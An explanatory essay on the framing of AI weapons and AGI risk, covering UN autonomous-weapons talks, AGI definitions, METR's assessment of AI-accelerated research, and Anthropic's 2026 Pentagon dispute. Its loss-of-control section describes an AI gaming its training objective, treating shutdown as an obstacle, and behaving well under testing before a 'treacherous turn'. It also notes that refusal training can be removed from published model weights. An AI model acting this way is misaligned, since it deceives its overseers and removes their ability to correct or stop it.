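# How regulators and commentators frame the risks of AI weapons and artificial general intelligence

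## What "AI weapons" and "AGI" mean, and what is feared from them

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as translating a letter, recognizing a face or writing software. Governments connect it with dangers ranging from a leaked medical record to human extinction, and officials often put the whole range on one list. In May 2024, four US senators from both parties published a 31-page plan for AI legislation, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, 2024). Its topics include the workforce, elections, privacy and national security, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that it also covers deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video of a person or event). The senators also ask committees to consider whether parts of the Pentagon's policy on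 fully autonomous lethal weapons should become law, and they ask for a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

AI already causes harm through privacy violations, lost jobs and deepfakes. People fear autonomous weapons and AGI mostly for what these might do later and on a much larger scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, defines a risk as catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and as existential if humanity would die out or never recover its full potential. Some US state laws set a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at dozens of deaths or injuries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in October 2026 that its products could pose "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News'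 *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

### Three meanings of "AI weapons"

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, a flying munition several decades old, is a simple example. A crew launches it toward an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes. Nobody approves the particular target, so using the Harpy this way would violate a treaty that required a person to approve each one. A rule about "AI" might not cover the Harpy, though, because it needs very little that an engineer today would call AI.

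Armies also use AI to recommend targets to a person, who then decides. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the magazine's account is right, the army would have complied with a treaty that required human approval of every target. A useful rule would have to cover how long officers spend on each target, what they can check, and what error rate commanders accept.

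AI can help someone make a weapon without being part of the weapon itself. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small US drug-discovery company demonstrated this in 2022 with a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally penalized toxicity. When they reversed that setting, the model proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. The team made none of them. Rules about approving targets do not apply at this stage because there is no target yet. The ban on chemical weapons applies to whoever makes the agent, but it does not specify which requests a software developer's model should refuse.

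Lawmakers can try to fill that gap by requiring developers of the largest general-purpose models to test whether their models help with weapons. Such a law would not cover the Harpy or Lavender, and it would not have covered Urbina's model, which was small and specialized.

Grey and Segerie classify autonomous weapons, bioweapons and cyberattacks as misuse because in each case a person intends the harm. This works for classifying causes, but it is less useful to someone drafting a law, who has to decide whether to bind an army, the officer using the system or a software company. The broad term "AI-enabled weapon", which covers any weapon or targeting process that uses AI, has the same drawback.

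### What would count as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), a study of Senate hearings, quotes definitions from two companies that are trying to build it. OpenAI's, from 2018, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs a supervisor at every step would not meet this definition, however capable it is, and neither would one that excels only at tasks nobody pays for. It is unclear whether physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, counts as "economically valuable work". If it does, AGI would require very good robots.

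Google's 2024 definition of AGI describes AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain". It leaves out robots and wages, and it sets no standard that a system must meet. Read literally, it requires only the aim, so a failed attempt would qualify.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, proposes a pass mark. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. A machine that beat most specialists at their jobs but could not store such memories might meet OpenAI's definition and still fail this test. The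 reverse is also possible, because a machine that was only as capable as a well-educated adult in all ten abilities would pass, yet do worse than professionals in most fields. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" could therefore start in quite different years depending on which definition it used.

Some critics reject the category. Leach draws on the linguist Emily Bender, who calls such systems "everything machines" and argues that companies credit them with the successes of narrow tools.

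"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which is further off than AGI. In the United States the word now also has an official use. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) notes that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. An agency may therefore call an ordinary chatbot "SI", even though researchers who warn of superintelligence mean a machine that nobody has built.

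### From weapons to mass harm

The fear of faster escalation rests on an analogy with finance. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped to knock about 9% off a leading US share index within minutes, before prices recovered. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, wrote in *Army of None* (2018) of a possible "flash war". If two opposing forces had weapons that were allowed to return fire on their own, a sensor error could cause one side's weapon to treat a maneuver as an attack and shoot. The other side's weapons would return fire within seconds, and commanders on both sides would learn what had happened only after the exchange had grown. Neither side can rule this out by testing, because the other's software is secret. No one has the power to halt a war the way a stock exchange can suspend trading.

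People start wars by mistake too, and machines do not panic as people do. The danger also depends on where armies permit automatic fire. Ships have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, and a weapon that shoots only at missiles gives an enemy little to retaliate for.

A second worry is that AI weapons could make leaders more willing to fight. If machines replace soldiers, leaders can attack without expecting deaths among their own troops, and so lose one reason for restraint. This argument applies equally to bombers and remotely piloted drones, and the record is mixed. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. He might well have gone ahead if a pilot had died. Uncrewed weapons may make small clashes both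 more common and easier to stop, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

The most direct route from AI weapons to mass death is cheap attack at scale. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued this for years. Ordinary small weapons need people to aim them, and remotely piloted drones need pilots, so a massacre takes many participants, who may refuse, tire or talk. If weapons can find their own victims, a handful of people can launch as many as they can buy, and software can pick the victims by age, sex or uniform. However, small drones carry little explosive and do not fly far, and nets and guns stop some of them. Radio jamming, one of the most common defenses, cuts the link to the pilot, so it is much less effective against a drone that doesn't need one.

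Low cost also affects who can get such weapons. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard and count, whereas a crude autonomous weapon can be built from a shop-bought drone, a camera, image-recognition software and an explosive. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades over Mosul in 2016 and 2017 from shop-bought drones flown by human operators. Software that replaced the operators could spread by copying. A treaty among states would not bind such groups, though it could reduce the number of military-grade designs that leak to them.

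A final fear is that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous weapon makes a fatal error, a problem the philosopher Robert Sparrow set out in 2007. If such a weapon kills a column of surrendering soldiers, the commander did not choose them as targets and perhaps could not have foreseen the attack. The programmer wrote the code years earlier for other conditions, and punishing the machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths. Opponents reply that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for that decision, and that the state stays liable in any case. This reply works well for recklessness but less well when a weapon passed every test and then failed. The harm from one such failure would be on a familiar scale, but thousands of units running the same software can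 make the same mistake on the same day.

Armies already use some autonomy in combat, so the debate about AI weapons partly concerns systems that inspectors could examine, while the debate about AGI depends much more on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet.

### From AGI to mass harm

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The argument that this could happen has several steps, each of which can be disputed. Developers train a system by rewarding results they can measure, and it may learn to produce those results in ways they did not want. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming and note that early examples exist. If the system is capable enough to plan, it may treat being switched off as an obstacle, since it can achieve nothing while off. It may then behave well under testing and differently once people rely on it, which Grey and Segerie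 call a treacherous turn. If it also helps to design its successors, its abilities may grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. Skeptics mostly dispute the middle steps. It is nearly a truism that shutdown would get in the way of a goal, but whether training produces systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how developers train them.

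The fear of misuse doesn't depend on such a theory, because the system does what its user asks and the user wants to kill people. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so that one determined person could do what used to take a team of experts with large resources. A developer can train a model to refuse, but once a company publishes the model's parameters, anyone with the skill can train the refusal away. How much AI adds to the danger depends on the bottleneck. A model that gives expert answers helps would-be poisoners a great deal if they lack knowledge, but less if they lack laboratory skill and materials.

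Concentration of power works more slowly. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police, tax officials and engineers, who can strike, desert or refuse an order. A government or company with AI that did their work would no longer have to keep them content. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, even though everyone might survive it. This fear is in tension with the fear of losing control of AI. A dictator can use AGI to stay in power only if it obeys, so the closer someone thinks we are to solving the technical problem of obedience, the more they should worry about dictators.

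A race between states makes all of this more likely. Each government might prefer that everyone go slowly and test thoroughly, but cuts its own testing short for fear that a rival will finish first and dictate terms. Grey and Segerie therefore class races as an amplifier of other risks rather than a separate kind of harm. The case for racing assumes that the winner will control what it has built. Two governments that both expected to lose control would have little reason to race, so warnings about loss of control are also arguments for an agreement.

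The fears about AI weapons and AGI overlap in a few ways. Autonomous weapons would provide an army that never refuses an order, which is necessary for the feared concentration of power. Military competition intensifies the race to build AGI. And a system that had escaped control would be more dangerous if someone had already connected it to weapons.

### AI capability in late 2026

The urgency of AGI fears depends partly on how fast AI is progressing, and the best outside look at that speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance, computing and staffing data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks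 about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. On November 10, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first released in 2023. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that meeting the threshold this way requires two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, with automation plausibly behind a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its decision on how fast its work is advancing in general and on what it expects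 future models to do, not on anything its current models had already shown. The policy's other route to the threshold is a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. AI is therefore speeding up AI development considerably, though people still do a large part of the work.

### What a frame is

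Regulators and commentators can agree on the facts about a risk and still describe it so differently that they end up wanting different laws. In a 1993 article, *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, the political scientist Robert Entman gave the standard account of how this happens. Framing something, in Entman's sense, means selecting some aspects of it and making them stand out in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy.

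Two descriptions of the news from Anthropic appeared within days of each other, which makes it a convenient test. Both concern the risk that people lose control of AI development as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic's own description is in the filing and policy that Zinner quotes. The other is in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that keeps building better AI.

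| | Anthropic | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The company may lose sight of parts of its own research and notice a speed-up only afterward | Full self-improvement may be less than a year away, and time to respond is running out |
| Cause | Growing use of Claude in research, and indicators that lag behind events | AI doing AI research with no clear bottleneck, at labs that could stop and have not |
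| Judgment | Serious, but compatible with carrying on under safeguards (implied) | Grim, and likely to kill everyone if it happens this fast |
| Remedy | Record critical development work, watch staff and AI systems for threats, publish risk reports with outside review | Congress should subpoena the evidence; stopping the labs is possible |

Mowshowitz and Anthropic hardly differ over the numbers, since Mowshowitz accepts METR's doubling and Anthropic's threshold is itself a doubling. They disagree about the cause of the problem, and therefore about the remedy. Better records are a sensible remedy if the problem is poor visibility, but will only document the problem if it is that the labs keep going.

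Entman added that a text need not contain all four parts, and that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Readers have to infer Anthropic's judgment, for instance, from its decision to continue. Its policy also lists stricter safety measures for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". That sentence introduces competition as a cause and makes a remedy that binds every developer at once begin to look necessary.

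## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Efforts to find a rule that binds everyone at once began earlier for autonomous weapons than for AGI. In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other nongovernmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The next month, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. He treated them as a threat to the right to life, which people also have in peacetime, so his argument covered armed police robots and border guns as well as military weapons.

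In November 2013 the governments party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The CCW dates from 1980, and its parties regulate weapons by adding a protocol for each type. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, which gave campaigners an encouraging precedent.

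The move to the CCW narrowed the subject to armed conflict, so policing dropped out. Most participants were now disarmament diplomats and military lawyers, who asked whether a weapon could comply with the laws of war. They worked by consensus, which in CCW practice lets any of the 128 parties block a decision. This power to block decisions probably made the forum more acceptable to the states with the most advanced weapons.

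Progress was slow. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In December 2021 they told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the GGE on LAWS (2022) recorded. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In a speech in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch representative calls this "a carefully crafted formula". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so supporters and opponents of binding rules could both accept the wording. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

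### The case for new rules

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, bases its case on human dignity. It argues that a soldier who aims at someone can decide not to shoot, even when the law allows it. Software that matches a heat signature or a face to a stored pattern cannot reconsider in this way, and its victims die because of a classification that nobody considered. The campaign calls this "digital dehumanisation". In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, jointly appealed for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

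Skeptics of the dignity argument reply that artillery also kills people whom no one has individually considered, and that their families have no reason to find those deaths easier to accept. Campaigners can point out that most states have banned antipersonnel mines, which also kill whoever triggers them. But artillery shells remain lawful, so dignity alone does not explain why selecting targets by sensor is worse than shelling. The dignity argument is stronger against weapons that target people than against weapons that target radars.

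Human Rights Watch has added a legal argument to the worry that nobody will be responsible for a machine's fatal error. Courts can convict a commander for a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to act. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the commander would have no subordinate's crime to answer for. Prosecutors would have to prove the commander's own intent or recklessness, which is hard if the weapon had passed its tests. Holding the state liable can help victims get compensation, but it does not put any individual on trial. Under one of the 2019 principles, accountability cannot pass to a machine, but the principle does not specify which person is accountable.

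The Red Cross puts more weight on unpredictable effects. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. If a bus of refugees drives into the area after launch, the user's assessment will be out of date and nobody will redo it.

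Gunners face a similar problem whenever a shell or missile takes time to arrive, and a commander can assess the risk for a whole area and period in advance. This argument is fair when the area is small and the flight is short, but it gets weaker as either grows. That is why the Red Cross wants limits on both area and duration, and a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough.

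"Human control" had long meant that a soldier makes the decision to kill, but in November 2026 the Red Cross also used loss of control, the central fear about AGI, as a reason for an arms treaty. Its statement on that month's CCW conference pointed to signs that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. On November 24 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no technology should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

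### The case against a treaty

Russia holds that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. On this view, they apply to every weapon, including those nobody had imagined when states wrote the laws, and an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from fighters is illegal whether a person or a machine carries it out. A special treaty could create confusion about whether the general rules still apply in full, and its definitions could soon be obsolete. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia also argued in a 2024 working paper that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

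General rules leave the hard questions open. Two armies can both accept that attacks must be proportionate and still disagree on whether a weapon may search for targets for ten minutes or ten hours. States have also added specific bans to general law before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, although a rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering had long existed.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a working paper of November 4, 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes, it argues that governments can revise a nonbinding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also disputes that anyone has shown a need for new legal limits. The Pentagon has its own rules on autonomy, so a voluntary text could largely spread practices that the United States already follows.

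A state can drop a voluntary norm as quickly as it adopted it, and such a norm offers little protection against an enemy that never intended to follow it. Supporters of the voluntary approach can answer that a treaty doesn't bind states that stay out either, and that the major powers might at least accept a non-binding text.

Voluntary texts on military AI have not kept the support of the major powers, even though nobody could have enforced them. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summits cover military AI in general, including logistics, intelligence and decision support, and produce only voluntary texts. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint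 for action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and both the United States and China declined.

The American paper also argues that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued for years that soldiers often kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its programmers can make it hold fire until someone has clearly attacked. If this is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

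Arkin's argument is more convincing about restraint than about recognizing targets. A weapon can hit the target its software selected even when that target is the wrong person. Tanks have a distinctive shape, but telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or noticing that someone is trying to surrender, depends on context. Commanders might also approve more strikes near civilians if they trust the weapon's precision. No army has published the comparison that would settle whether autonomous weapons spare civilians. Even a favorable result would only be a reason to make armies prove how well each weapon performs, which is a form of regulation.

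### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

Most supporters of new law do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and restricting all others. States have proposed their own versions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a draft "Protocol VI" from 14 sponsors, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. Its *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a rival set of draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan and others, with prohibitions "on the basis of international humanitarian law". A ban on that basis covers only weapons that armies could never lawfully use, while the Red Cross would also ban some weapons that armies could now argue are legal.

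A hypothetical loitering munition circles and dives like the Harpy but uses a camera and software trained to recognize mobile air-defense launchers. Its crew sends it to search a ten-by-ten-kilometer square for two hours. Under the Red Cross approach, a military lawyer would take roughly these steps.

1. **Is it an autonomous weapon?** The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This munition does all three. If the crew had instead chosen a particular launcher and the moment of attack, the version that the experts adopted in September 2026 would not cover it.
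2. **Does it target people?** It looks for vehicles, so it passes, even though a strike would kill the launcher's crew. If an engineer retrained the same camera to look for men with rifles, the munition would be illegal.
3. **Can the crew predict its effects?** Fixed software that engineers have tested against decoys, bad weather and similar civilian trucks may pass. Software that keeps learning after launch probably would not.
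4. **Are the limits on its use tight enough?** Two hours over an empty desert may be acceptable. Two hours over a town is much harder to justify, because fire engines and cranes can look like launchers and the crew cannot know who will be standing near them. The crew could shorten the search, shrink the square or keep a radio link so that someone can call off the attack.

The rule would also be hard to police, because the lawful and unlawful versions look identical from outside and may differ only in a software file. A strict requirement that someone can always intervene would depend on a radio link, and armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam radios. The requirement would therefore rule out the munition in the conditions for which armies buy it.

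The text the GGE adopted by consensus on September 4, 2026 is much softer. It calls for responsible human command, appropriate limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also calls for measures against bias in data and against people's tendency to trust machines too much. A state that wanted to use the munition over the town could decide for itself that its limits were appropriate and that a radio link was not feasible. The Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles. According to 日本時事新聞, it also said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make the final text.

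Even this text was hard to agree on. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus only on the basis of its own reading of the elements. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, nevertheless welcomed "an important step" in a post reproduced in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Evidence from the battlefield

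News reports often treat all drones as autonomous weapons. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) links the call for a treaty to autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere. The article describes serious harm, including a weekend of drone attacks in Sudan that reportedly killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children. However, it gives no evidence that software chose the targets, and human pilots could have caused all of this harm by flying the drones remotely.

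The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters a year earlier. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had picked its own target in that battle, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

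In Ukraine, the well-documented use of autonomy is narrower. Radio jamming often cuts the link to a drone during its final approach, so developers have added software that keeps following a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A person still selects the target, so most such drones would fall outside the GGE's definition.

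Some drones reportedly go further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked targets without human help on a small scale. In June 2025, after examining the components of Russia's V2U drone, Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets. The first claim comes from a manufacturer and the second from Russia's enemy, and both are more convincing about what the drones can do than about how often they do it. Investigators can identify a processor and a camera in a drone's wreckage, but they can rarely tell whether a person approved its last strike.

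The evidence from Gaza mainly concerns AI that recommends targets. *+972 Magazine* described Lavender, which marked people, and the Gospel, which proposed buildings to bomb. It reported that the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after a sample check found the system right about 90% of the time. The magazine's sources said Lavender had marked roughly 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Israel disputes this account and says analysts check targets independently. In both accounts, officers approved the attacks, so a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would probably not apply. The treaty talks therefore largely leave out the practice behind the most detailed public allegations of mass harm from military AI.

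### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. The experts' mandate was about to expire, so the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

On October 29 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. The previous year's resolution had called only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The United States had voted for a milder resolution in 2023, so its position hardened as the majority's request became more specific.

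Other counts are lower because they measure stronger commitments. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument in general, and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of those 76 are CCW parties, just over half of the membership. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* midway through the conference. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research is Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team, so all three counts come from advocates. The UN vote is the firmest evidence of wide support, though voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty.

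The supporters would have won under majority rule. The conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure, and met informally all week. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had blocked the opening over the European Union's speaking rights. The final document confirms that the conference did not adopt the agenda but does not name the state responsible.

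The proposals differed in what the experts would write and how long they would have. The table follows the comparison in 日本時事新聞.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nonbinding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
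| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that openly favors a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the delegates moved from a protocol to an instrument of undecided form. By Thursday evening, opponents had put the main parts of the protocol proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" in stages. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen in the closed meeting showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and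 "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

Rauf gave Deen a similar account. The final document partly supports it, since the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The claim that Russia insisted on the change rests on what people in and around a closed meeting told others. It fits Russia's October vote and its stated view of the law, and there is little reason to doubt it. The account of that night is less clear about the American role, but the United States had openly asked for a nonbinding result.

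Supporters made too much of the word "elaborate", however. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty five years later. The more important difference is that the cybercrime committee had to write a convention, while the CCW's experts have to write "an instrument" and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

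The experts will meet on March 1–5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and for ten more days in 2028, for a total of 20 days. The seven treaty supporters wanted more than that for 2027 alone. The experts must specify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those rules into practice, and consider whether the law needs to develop further. The document endorses the elements from September as a basis. Every decision requires consensus, so a state that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in 2028.

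Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are accurate. The outcome is progress compared with 2023, because the experts had spent three years listing elements and now have to draft a whole document, but it is a defeat compared with what most states in the room had asked for. The mandate also leaves the main dispute unresolved, since Russia and the United States have not accepted any new legal limit and the majority still wants one.

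Løvold concludes that serious states must now negotiate outside the CCW. When CCW talks on landmines and later on cluster munitions disappointed them, groups of willing states negotiated bans through the separate Ottawa and Oslo processes, which no single opponent could veto. Rauf expects supporters to decide on a similar route for autonomous weapons after seeing what the experts achieve by 2028.

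A treaty joined only by willing states would have a serious gap. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan but not those neighbors. Supporters of separate treaties reply that a ban can stigmatize a weapon and discourage even states that never sign. Recent events have weakened this reply. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and it joined Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland in moving to leave the landmine treaty. These governments had accepted the bans for years, but they cited the threat from Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, because armies are already adding more autonomy to their drones to cope with jamming.

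### Military and civilian AI in separate rooms

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two separate bodies and limited them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and is to publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other participants. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems.

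The UN discusses AGI alongside privacy, jobs and deepfakes, but handles autonomous weapons separately. There is a practical case for this. Many governments would refuse to discuss their weapons in front of a broad audience of companies and academics, and a dispute about drones could easily stop work on less contentious problems. The laws of war also give the CCW's delegates a shared vocabulary that the civilian bodies don't have.

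This division leaves some problems outside the remits of both the scientific panel and the CCW. An army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model. The scientific panel can assess how often the model makes things up when it summarizes patients' records, but not when it summarizes intelligence on people whom the army may bomb. The CCW's experts would take up the intelligence summaries only if the model became part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. The REAIM summits cover this use, but they can only make recommendations.

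## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

Few American laws deal specifically with how the military may use a general-purpose AI model, so for a time the most specific limits on its use of Claude came from the supplier, Anthropic. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, with that policy in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

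### From contract talks to a blacklist

In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Meanwhile, on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

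On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat made sense only if Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

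Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. But the government's lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley.

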